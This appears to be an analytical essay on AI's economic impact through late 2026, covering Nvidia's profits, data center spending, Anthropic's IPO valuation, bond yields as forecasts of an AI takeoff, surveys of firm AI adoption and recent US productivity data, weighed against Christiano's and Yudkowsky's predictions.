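In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. About 93% of the revenue came from data centers. Much of this revenue is also counted in the capital spending that Amazon, Microsoft and others report, so the two shouldn't be added together. Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, which it could hardly have done if rivals had competed away its markup. Its shares also rose roughly eightfold between September 2021 and the end of 2025, while those of Google's parent company and of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, rose less than threefold.

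Some signs suggest that his forecast was early rather than entirely wrong. Google has begun selling systems built around its own AI chips and spent heavily on inventory for them in the third quarter of 2026. Investors also turned to other suppliers in 2026. By the end of June, the market values of the three largest memory makers had surged, while the shares of seven big technology companies, including Nvidia, had together fallen 10%, according to Semafor.

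Still, Nvidia's profits have been enormous and public for years, and competitors haven't come close to eliminating them. This counts against Christiano's assumption that large profits quickly attract competition. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because a leading chip and its software may be harder to copy than a leading model.

### A wager on later impact

Expectations about AI drive most of this spending, and the companies say so fairly openly. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could have a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Meta admitted that its Muse models are expensive to run and said it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

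This spending is using up the companies' spare cash. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies generated $62 billion in cash after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

The four companies will also have to replace much of what they buy within several years. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest goes to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies divided $730 billion this way, and the data centers lasted 20 years on average, their 2026 purchases alone would lose about $92 billion of value each year. The companies would have to earn that back as well as pay for electricity,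 staff and the next year's servers. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, finds that economists disagree about whether AI's benefits will be large enough. Daron Acemoglu doubts that today's models can bring very large gains to the whole economy, while Erik Brynjolfsson expects massive ones.

Some of the spending serves existing customers. Anthropic says it can't get enough computing to meet demand, and better ad models already bring in revenue for Google and Meta. But serving current customers doesn't require doubling capital spending in a year. Soto and colleagues concluded in July that the evidence fit a "buildout phase", in which investment comes before any broad change in productivity or jobs.

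Christiano expected investors to pay for AI largely in the hope of later profit, while Yudkowsky mainly expected huge profits to come first. The boom therefore supports Christiano's view of how investors behave, even if the data centers turn out to be a bad investment. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will transform the rest of the economy before AGI, because people can build data centers for a technology that later disappoints.

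If the four companies halved their spending, investment would fall by about $365 billion a year. Half of that would have gone on imports, so American producers would lose roughly $180 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. Share prices would probably also fall and reduce consumer spending, which is why Baker thinks the economy is vulnerable to a collapse. Cheaper loans and available construction workers would help housing make up some of the loss, though perhaps not quickly.

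If investment fell sharply, people would still have the AI systems they already use, and could probably run them more cheaply as data center owners competed to fill idle machines. British railway investment fell by more than half within a few years of its 1847 peak, and passengers still used the tracks for generations. But most of the money in a data center goes on servers, so after about six years without new investment, its owners would have little left except the building and its power supply.

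## Do the market values of AI firms count as economic impact?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That was almost 19 times its annualized revenue, and it was operating at a loss. But a share price is only a forecast of profits, and it isn't part of GDP.

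Investors discount profits that they expect later, because they have to wait for the money and may never get it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 of profit expected next year is worth $100 today, while $110 expected in ten years is worth about $42. If profit grows at a constant rate forever, adding up all the discounted years gives a short formula:

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

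With a 10% discount rate and profit growth of 4% a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $90 billion next year, which nobody expects of Anthropic. If its shareholders instead get nothing for five years, the company's value has to grow by 10% a year to compensate them for waiting. It would then be worth $2.4 trillion, and its profit in the sixth year would have to be about $145 billion.

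| Growth in profit after the sixth year | Sixth-year profit needed, 8% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $132 billion | $193 billion | $264 billion |
| 4% | $88 billion | $145 billion | $212 billion |
| 6% | $44 billion | $97 billion | $159 billion |

In the middle column, raising growth from 4% to 6% reduces the profit needed by a third. If sixth-year profit stays at $145 billion and growth rises from 4% to 7%, the company's value doubles to $3 trillion. Nobody knows Anthropic's growth rate in the 2030s to within three percentage points, so two sensible investors can read the same accounts and value the company at amounts that differ by a factor of two.

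If Anthropic kept 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would need about $480 billion in annual sales to earn $145 billion. That is six times its annualized revenue in October, and reaching it in six years would require growth of about 35% a year. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, so investors paying this price already expect growth to slow sharply.

The $145 billion is also an average over possible outcomes. A 10% chance of earning $1.45 trillion a year and a 90% chance of earning nothing would have the same average. So we can't tell from a high share price whether investors expect a large, ordinary software company or see a small chance of something that transforms the economy.

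### Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices

*Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) called Anthropic a $965 billion company when it filed to go public in October. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which made the company worth $2.01 trillion, and closed that day at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were 45% above it (Forlini), which puts the company's value at about $2.2 trillion.

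In less than two weeks, Anthropic's value thus rose from its low by about $700 billion, almost nine times its annual sales. Its output changed by far less over that period.

OpenAI's value is harder to know because its shares don't trade publicly. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times. Investors who bought less than 1% of the company therefore set the price for all of it. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it wanted. It still had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at the rate it expects to use cash in 2026.

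With a 10% discount rate and 4% growth, the two companies' latest valuations together imply about $330 billion of profit in the sixth year. At a 30% profit margin, that would require $1.1 trillion in revenue, close to 0.9% of this year's world GDP. Investors in just two companies are therefore betting on AI revenue approaching the "trillions" that Christiano expected and that Yudkowsky thought his own view ruled out.

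The share of the US stock market attributed to AI depends on which companies are counted. On the day Anthropic began trading, Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion, Nvidia $3.6 trillion and SpaceX about $1.95 trillion. Together with Anthropic, they were worth about $11 trillion, or a third of US GDP. Adding Apple, at $5.1 trillion, raises the total to half of GDP. But Apple mostly sells phones, Microsoft sold office software long before chatbots, and SpaceX launches rockets. Leaving out Google, Amazon and Meta would be as arbitrary as including Apple, so a percentage for "AI stocks" means little without a list of the companies it includes.

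### Tesla and Bitcoin

In 2021, Christiano predicted that speculative valuations would fund AI research worth a significant share of the world's economic output. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano meant valuations higher than those of Tesla or Bitcoin, and said both had soared without much effect on housing or steel production.

The valuations have risen as Christiano expected. Anthropic is now worth about $2 trillion, twice the figure Yudkowsky gave for Bitcoin at the time. Companies have raised much less by selling shares. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June 2026, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix $26.5 billion in July, and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November. These three offerings are among the largest in history, and together they equal about 0.14% of world product. Even capital spending by the four largest data center builders, which comes mostly from the profits of older businesses,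 is only about 0.6%. Christiano gave no date, so this part of his prediction could still come true.

Yudkowsky's remark has held up for housing, where US investment has fallen in most recent quarters, but less well for steel, because data centers have helped raise US demand. Some evidence also supports his broader point that a boom in one industry can leave others unchanged. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reported an analyst's finding in February that companies' non-AI equipment spending was falling across a worryingly broad range of industries.

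Bitcoin is a poor comparison in one respect. The investors who bought Anthropic's new shares gave their money to Anthropic, which can spend it on computing. Someone who buys a bitcoin usually pays its previous owner, and the money doesn't pay for anything new except, indirectly, more mining machines. After the offering, though, trading in Anthropic's shares works much like trading in bitcoin, because one investor pays another and the company gets nothing.

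### What a high price pays for

A high valuation makes capital cheap. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. To do so, it sold only about 5.4% of the company. At October's valuation, it would have had to sell 8.4% to raise the same amount. At a valuation of $100 billion, it would have had to sell most of the company, and would probably have raised less and built less.

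The money would cover more than three years of Anthropic's computing at its second-quarter rate of spending, but only about an eighth of its long-term computing contracts. If suppliers spent all of it on American data centers in a single year, and half of that spending went to imports, it would add about $41 billion to US output, or 0.13% of GDP. Output would rise by that much even if Anthropic never made a profit.

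The other effect is that shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Economists commonly estimate that Americans spend two to four cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. At three cents, each extra trillion dollars of share wealth raises spending by about $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of US GDP. Anthropic's rise in value from $965 billion to $2.2 trillion would add about $37 billion a year.

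The true figure for Anthropic is probably lower. Other companies and foreign investors own part of it, and employees usually can't sell until months after an offering. Its gains also go to unusually few people. Fortune's coverage of the offering, including the page for *Anthropic’s IPO is a bellwether—and a warning* (Brady, 2026), put the average employee's wealth at over $40 million. Under the three-cent rule, someone that rich would spend an extra $1.2 million a year, but many won't spend that much.

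The effect could be much larger for the market as a whole. Oxford Economics estimates that AI accounts for a third of US growth. Investment might explain only a sixth, which leaves about 0.4 percentage points for other causes. Gains in share wealth could explain all of that if they reached around $4.5 trillion in a year. A fall in share prices could likewise reduce consumer spending, even while more people were using AI companies' products.

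Both effects belong in a count of what AI has done to the economy so far, but the valuation itself doesn't.

### Is it a bubble?

One argument that AI firms are in a bubble is that so much has to go right for them. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies building AI infrastructure "risk bankruptcy" unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that investors were already worried about that spending, and the debt behind it, when Anthropic went public. Share prices also react strongly to small pieces of news. On December 4, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12% after a report that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months. Nvidia fell by 8%, partly because of a Senate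 hearing the day before.

Nvidia's price doesn't look like a bubble by the usual measure, though. At $3.6 trillion, it was worth about 14 times its latest quarterly profit scaled up to a year. With a 10% discount rate, that implies growth of less than 3% a year, even though its revenue had just doubled. Investors seem to expect its boom to end fairly soon. But Nvidia's profits depend on its customers' spending, which depends on optimism about AI, so its profits could collapse along with other AI firms' share prices.

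Wachter and Wachter assume that AI companies aren't wasting money and infer what the companies must believe from how much they invest. They calculate that investment on the scale expected by 2027 makes sense only if AI has raised productivity in its own sector about 2.7-fold. That alone would add about five percentage points to US GDP by 2030. They then allow for another jump of the same size in 2028 and again in 2029, each with a 50% chance. In the highest scenario, GDP gains 58 points by 2030, still short of a doubling in four years, and AI makes up 39% of the economy.

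The 50% is an assumption meant to represent complete uncertainty, so the upper scenarios are weak evidence about what anyone expects. Managers can also be collectively wrong, as the builders of many railways were. For the longer run, the paper uses the valuation of the whole stock market to infer expected growth of about 7% a year. By the same formula as before, if shares pay dividends of about 1% of their price and investors demand a return of 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. But American companies also return a lot of cash by buying back their own shares, and counting those buybacks would lower the estimate.

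### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices mix beliefs about the economy with beliefs about which companies will win. Interest rates on government debt don't depend on picking a winner, so some economists look there for signs that investors expect a takeoff. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the fact that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. People who expect to be dead have less reason still. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form:

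real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it at 1 or 2. With 1% for impatience, a γ of 1 and no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 19% growth, which means doubling in four years, gives 20%. A 30-year bond's rate averages over all 30 years, so four years of 19% growth and 26 years at 2% would raise it by only about 2.3 points, not counting any faster growth afterward.

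In 2026 the US government was paying about 2.7% above inflation to borrow for 30 years, which this formula can explain with growth of 1.7% and no takeoff. Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates of 2023, in their essay that year *AGI and the EMH*, that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underrating it. If markets are underrating it, anyone who foresees it could profit by borrowing now or betting that rates will rise.

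The more recent paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released new models. Surprisingly, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

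If γ is 2, the average decline corresponds to either a 0.049-point fall in expected annual growth or a 0.098-point fall in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to make investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely.

These results could be due to chance. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, results this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, but 13% of the time with 30 days. Thirty such declines would add up to about three percentage points, yet long-term yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so either other news pushed yields up a great deal or the estimate is too large.

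If the effect is real, it may not come from pessimism about growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, points out that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. Investors would then accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion.

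AI might also enrich shareholders while making workers anxious enough to save more in safe bonds. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions about interest rates. In one, people rush to invest to own part of the AI economy, and rates rise. In the other, the rate on safe debt drops to near zero while growth climbs from 2% to 11%. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of other models. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

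Professional investors don't agree either. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) takes high long-term yields as a sign that the market expects AI to speed up growth, while PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI could lower real rates for years even if it eventually raises growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected growth of about 7% raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, because people save more as a precaution when the future is so uncertain.

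Ordinary interest rates are therefore much weaker evidence against a coming takeoff than they seemed in 2023. The simplest explanation for ordinary rates alongside very high share prices is that investors expect AI companies to earn a great deal in an economy that grows roughly as usual. Yudkowsky would expect markets to look like this until AGI arrives, since he doubted that most people would see it coming. Christiano expected investors to see it coming and spend accordingly. If long-term rates are still ordinary when AI is close to doing all human cognitive work, Christiano will seem to have been too confident in investors' foresight, no matter how much they paid for AI shares.

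## How many firms use AI, and how heavily?

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI today, based on surveys and payment records, range from about 20% to 90%.

The US Census Bureau asks employers about AI every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results, and in the latest survey, 25.0% of firms said they had used AI. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, can see which of its customers buy AI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that more than half do.

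Executives give higher figures still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in four countries, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, covers a survey of workers and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. For Europe, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

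| Measure | Sample | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau (Kent Applied) | US employers; about 20,000 replies each time | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms (to November 1, 2026) |
| Ramp payments (Kharazian) | Over 85,000 US businesses | Any payment for AI during the month | 56.8% of firms (October 2026) |
| Household survey (Allen) | US workers | Any use of generative AI at work | 41% of workers (November 2025) |
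| Atlanta Fed (Allen) | US executives | The firm uses AI | 78% of workers are at such firms (November 2025) |
| Four-country survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Nearly 6,000 executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% of firms (published February 2026) |
| McKinsey (Benaich) | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
| Eurostat (Cyprus Mail) | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | 20% of firms (2025) |

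### Why the numbers disagree

Some of these measures count firms and others count workers. In the United States, 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the 12 weeks to early October, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, uses the same survey answers from the winter of 2025–26 to estimate AI use at 18% if every firm counts once and 32% if firms count in proportion to their staff.

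Allen thinks differences in samples and weighting are probably the biggest reason for the disagreement, but they leave most of the gap between the Census Bureau and the Atlanta Fed unexplained. The Atlanta Fed's 78% figure weights firms by number of employees, and weighting the Census answers the same way closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two.

The wording of the question probably matters more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably have said no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that use by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17%. In manufacturing, it more than doubled.

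In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government language. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) describes the resulting confusion. But the share answering yes fell only from 24.6% just before the change to 24.2% just after, so the figures still seem comparable.

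The measures also cover different time periods. The Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a quarter will usually answer no. Ramp counts any payment during the month, even for a subscription that nobody opens. McKinsey counts an organization that regularly uses AI in just one business function, so one marketing team would be enough at a company with 50,000 employees. 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

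Ramp's data are biased in both directions. They miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. But firms that choose a young financial software company for their cards are probably keener on new technology than most.

Managers may also not know how much their staff use AI. In the Census paper, 41% of workers were at firms where someone used AI for work tasks. At about the same time, 35% of all workers said in the household survey that they had used generative AI at work in the past week. For both figures to be right, about 86% of the staff at those firms would have to use AI every week, which is hard to believe. So the people who fill in the Census form probably don't know about much of their colleagues' AI use. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement, since executives report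 such high rates. But executives may know about AI use that the person filling in the form doesn't.

Adoption is rising by all of these measures, though their levels differ. The Census figure rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in a year, and at that pace half of American firms would use AI by early 2030. In the EU, the share rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Rates vary widely between European countries: Denmark reached 42%, while The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts Romania at 5.2%. The same EU rules on AI apply in both countries, so they can't explain the eightfold difference.

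### Light use at most firms

A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help or the firm has rebuilt its whole business around AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Other evidence also suggests that AI use was light. In the household survey, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the past week. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Among American firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

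Firms also spend little on AI. The median firm in Ramp's data pays $16.32 per employee per month, less than many single subscriptions cost. Even for the top quarter of firms, AI was less than 1% of total spending in June, according to Kharazian's *AI spend is still tiny next to total enterprise spend* (2026).

A few firms spend far more. The table shows what American companies would spend on AI in a year if they all spent as much per employee as each group of firms on Ramp, assuming about 135 million private-sector jobs.

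| Firms on Ramp | AI spending per employee per month | If every private US employer spent as much |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $16.32 | $26 billion a year (0.08% of GDP) |
| Top 10% | $801 | $1.3 trillion a year (4% of GDP) |
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $16.5 trillion a year (51% of GDP) |

The middle row would bring AI revenue into the trillions that Christiano expected, while the bottom row is absurd as a forecast. So whether AI becomes economically huge before AGI depends much more on whether ordinary firms come to use it as heavily as the top tenth do now than on how many more firms start using it.

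Much of the AI companies' business revenue comes from a small share of firms. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The research firm YipitData found less concentration, estimating that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn.

Kharazian describes Ramp's top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of the heaviest use of AI therefore depends on investors' money, as does some of the supply. If venture funding fell sharply, these companies might have to cut back even if they found the tools useful. Their spending also fluctuates a lot. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee among the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, perhaps partly because of summer holidays. By October, spending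 per employee had reached a new high.

Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share has grown fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This suggests AI is spreading beyond programming, but the increase covers only four months and may come from a few large customers.

Use is also growing much faster than spending. In October, OpenAI's revenue from usage charges on Ramp grew by 2.1% and Anthropic's by 0.5%, while the average price of processing the same amount of text fell by 21%. Firms must therefore have used over a quarter more AI than in September for almost the same money.

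### Is AI working on its own?

Stevens (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If firms had handed whole jobs to AI agents, the agents could work through the weekend. In Ramp's records, Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If AI use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%.

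This is good evidence that few companies run on AI without people, but weaker evidence about how much work the AI does. An engineer who gives an agent five hours of programming on a weekday produces the same weekly pattern as one who asks it questions all day. The share of weekend use could also have fallen because startups, whose staff often work weekends, adopted AI before ordinary companies did.

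The Census paper suggests the same, since two-thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to help people with tasks, not to take over tasks. But the firms answered last winter, before much of the year's growth in spending on agents.

### Faster than the personal computer?

AI has spread among individuals faster than most earlier technologies. It took about three years to reach half of Americans, compared with decades for the telephone, according to an estimate by the journalist Derek Thompson cited in *Over 90% of AI spend comes from the top 10% of customers* (Neely, 2026). Half of American households had internet access by about 2001, six years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

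AI's lead over the personal computer is smaller at work. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and nearly half did by 1993. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 41% used generative AI at work. But AI had a large advantage, because these workers already had the computers and internet connections they needed, while an office in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars on each personal computer.

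Factories took decades to switch to electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and half by around 1919. These figures measure how much of the work electricity did, whereas the AI figures count anyone who has used AI at all. By the AI standard, a factory with a few electric lamps would have counted as an adopter decades before it replaced its steam engine. AI's share of business spending, which is less than 1% for most firms, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, AI isn't obviously ahead of where electricity was after four years.

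These comparisons also depend on the starting date. The Census question covers machine learning, which companies were using long before ChatGPT, so AI adoption looks much slower when measured from the 2010s than from ChatGPT's release.

### What adoption says about friction

Some heavily regulated industries use AI more than average, which suggests that laws aren't what kept most firms away from it. About 30% of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 18% of all firms. Health care was slightly above average in the latest Census survey, although it lags behind manufacturing and retail in Ramp's data. Firms have also been able to adopt AI roughly when they planned to. According to TechInformed, a Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that over 20% of businesses surveyed in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

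None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's argument about permission, because a drug company can use AI in every department and still wait years for approval. An adoption rate doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI on its main bottleneck from one that uses it on paperwork.

Light use also partly fits the threshold argument. Almost any firm can buy AI, and most have found little that is worth more than about $16 per employee. The big exception is programming, which Yudkowsky had allowed for. Gradualists can reply that every important technology goes through a period when many people use it a little and a few use it a lot, and that the rest will follow the top tenth. The causes of light use matter because firms can eventually reorganize their work but can't fix a model that is too unreliable for the job.

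For now, the median firm is catching up quickly from a very low base. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put its monthly AI spending at $11.38 per employee in June, up 43% in four months. At that rate, the median firm would take more than three and a half years to reach the $801 that the top tenth spend now. Christiano's prediction of trillions in revenue could come true without the median firm spending that much, but many more firms would have to become heavy users before AGI arrives.

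## Has AI raised productivity yet?

If most firms use AI lightly, it should have had only a small effect on productivity so far, and most economists who have looked for an effect find a small one. But American productivity has been growing faster than it did before the pandemic, and economists disagree about whether AI is part of the reason.

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, though the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3% (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). The BLS will probably revise the 3.6% up, because it published that figure before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter economic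 growth.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares recent growth with two earlier periods. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting total factor productivity (TFP).

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 1.3 points | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

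Output per hour has been growing one percentage point faster than it did in 2005–2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. Most of the rest came from firms using their staff and machines more intensively and giving workers more equipment and software, as they would in a data center boom.

The latest year looks worse. TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use workers and machines, fell by 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*. But this series is very noisy. Its annualized growth went from 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19% in the second quarter of 2026, and technology can't have changed that much in nine months. New data centers can also lower TFP at first, because they count as capital before they produce much.

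### Did the pickup start too early?

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest growth in the use of AI agents.

The economist Chad Syverson also thinks the timing counts against AI alone having started the acceleration. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, he dates it to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still a tiny part of the economy. During the pandemic, Americans had started more businesses and changed jobs more often, which could have moved people into more productive work. But AI may have started to contribute since then, which he considers more plausible the longer the acceleration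 lasts.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests instead that productivity growth rose because firms were shedding extra labor. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% after 2022, but output growth barely changed, whereas in the boom of the late 1990s it rose from about 3% to 5% a year. Annual growth in labor slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, enough to explain the whole pickup in productivity growth. Many firms had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had done this most. If that is the cause, the improvement will end once firms have shed the extra labor.

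Jason Furman, who was chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimates that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019, according to the Chinese business news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Yicai, 2026). Productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth. Half a percent of US GDP is still about $160 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue. Furman expects AI to help raise productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year.

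The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He has written that the 2025 figures suggest a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", according to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Furman's figure of 2.1% puts him ahead, but winning wouldn't show that AI was the cause. Even his colleague Daniel Rock, who expects him to win, thinks the AI now affecting the statistics is mainly the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new.

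### Industries that use AI most

If AI explains the pickup, industries that use it heavily should have improved more than others. In the information sector, which includes publishing, telecoms and data centers, output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) puts the sector's average since 2010 at 7.7%, so the latest rise was about six points faster than usual. Information makes up roughly 5% of US output, so those six points would add about 0.3 points to productivity growth in the whole economy. Some of the sector's gain probably comes from more servers per worker.

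The evidence is weaker for industries as a whole. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that an industry with an AI adoption rate ten percentage points higher than another's had productivity growth about two percentage points faster from late 2023 to mid-2025. But some of the heaviest adopters, such as the information sector, were growing quickly long before generative AI. Adoption explained only about 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. The gains were also narrow, since industries that produce 64% of the economy's value added made no net contribution.

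Syverson found a positive correlation between industries' AI use and their productivity growth, but it could easily be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, which became much more productive while using little AI, but he warns against dropping an industry just because it doesn't fit. CSIS tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity growth sped up. Those data end in 2024, so the result rules out an effect large enough to show up in whole industries by then, but it is little evidence about the effect of the much heavier use in 2026.

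### What executives and workers report

In a survey of executives in four countries by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

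An Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives, published in March 2026, was more encouraging. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that gains were generally positive and came mostly from greater efficiency and innovation rather than extra equipment. But the survey measured efficiency by revenue, so a firm that used AI to win customers from a rival would look more efficient even if the economy as a whole gained nothing. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes how companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an obvious reason to sound up to date.

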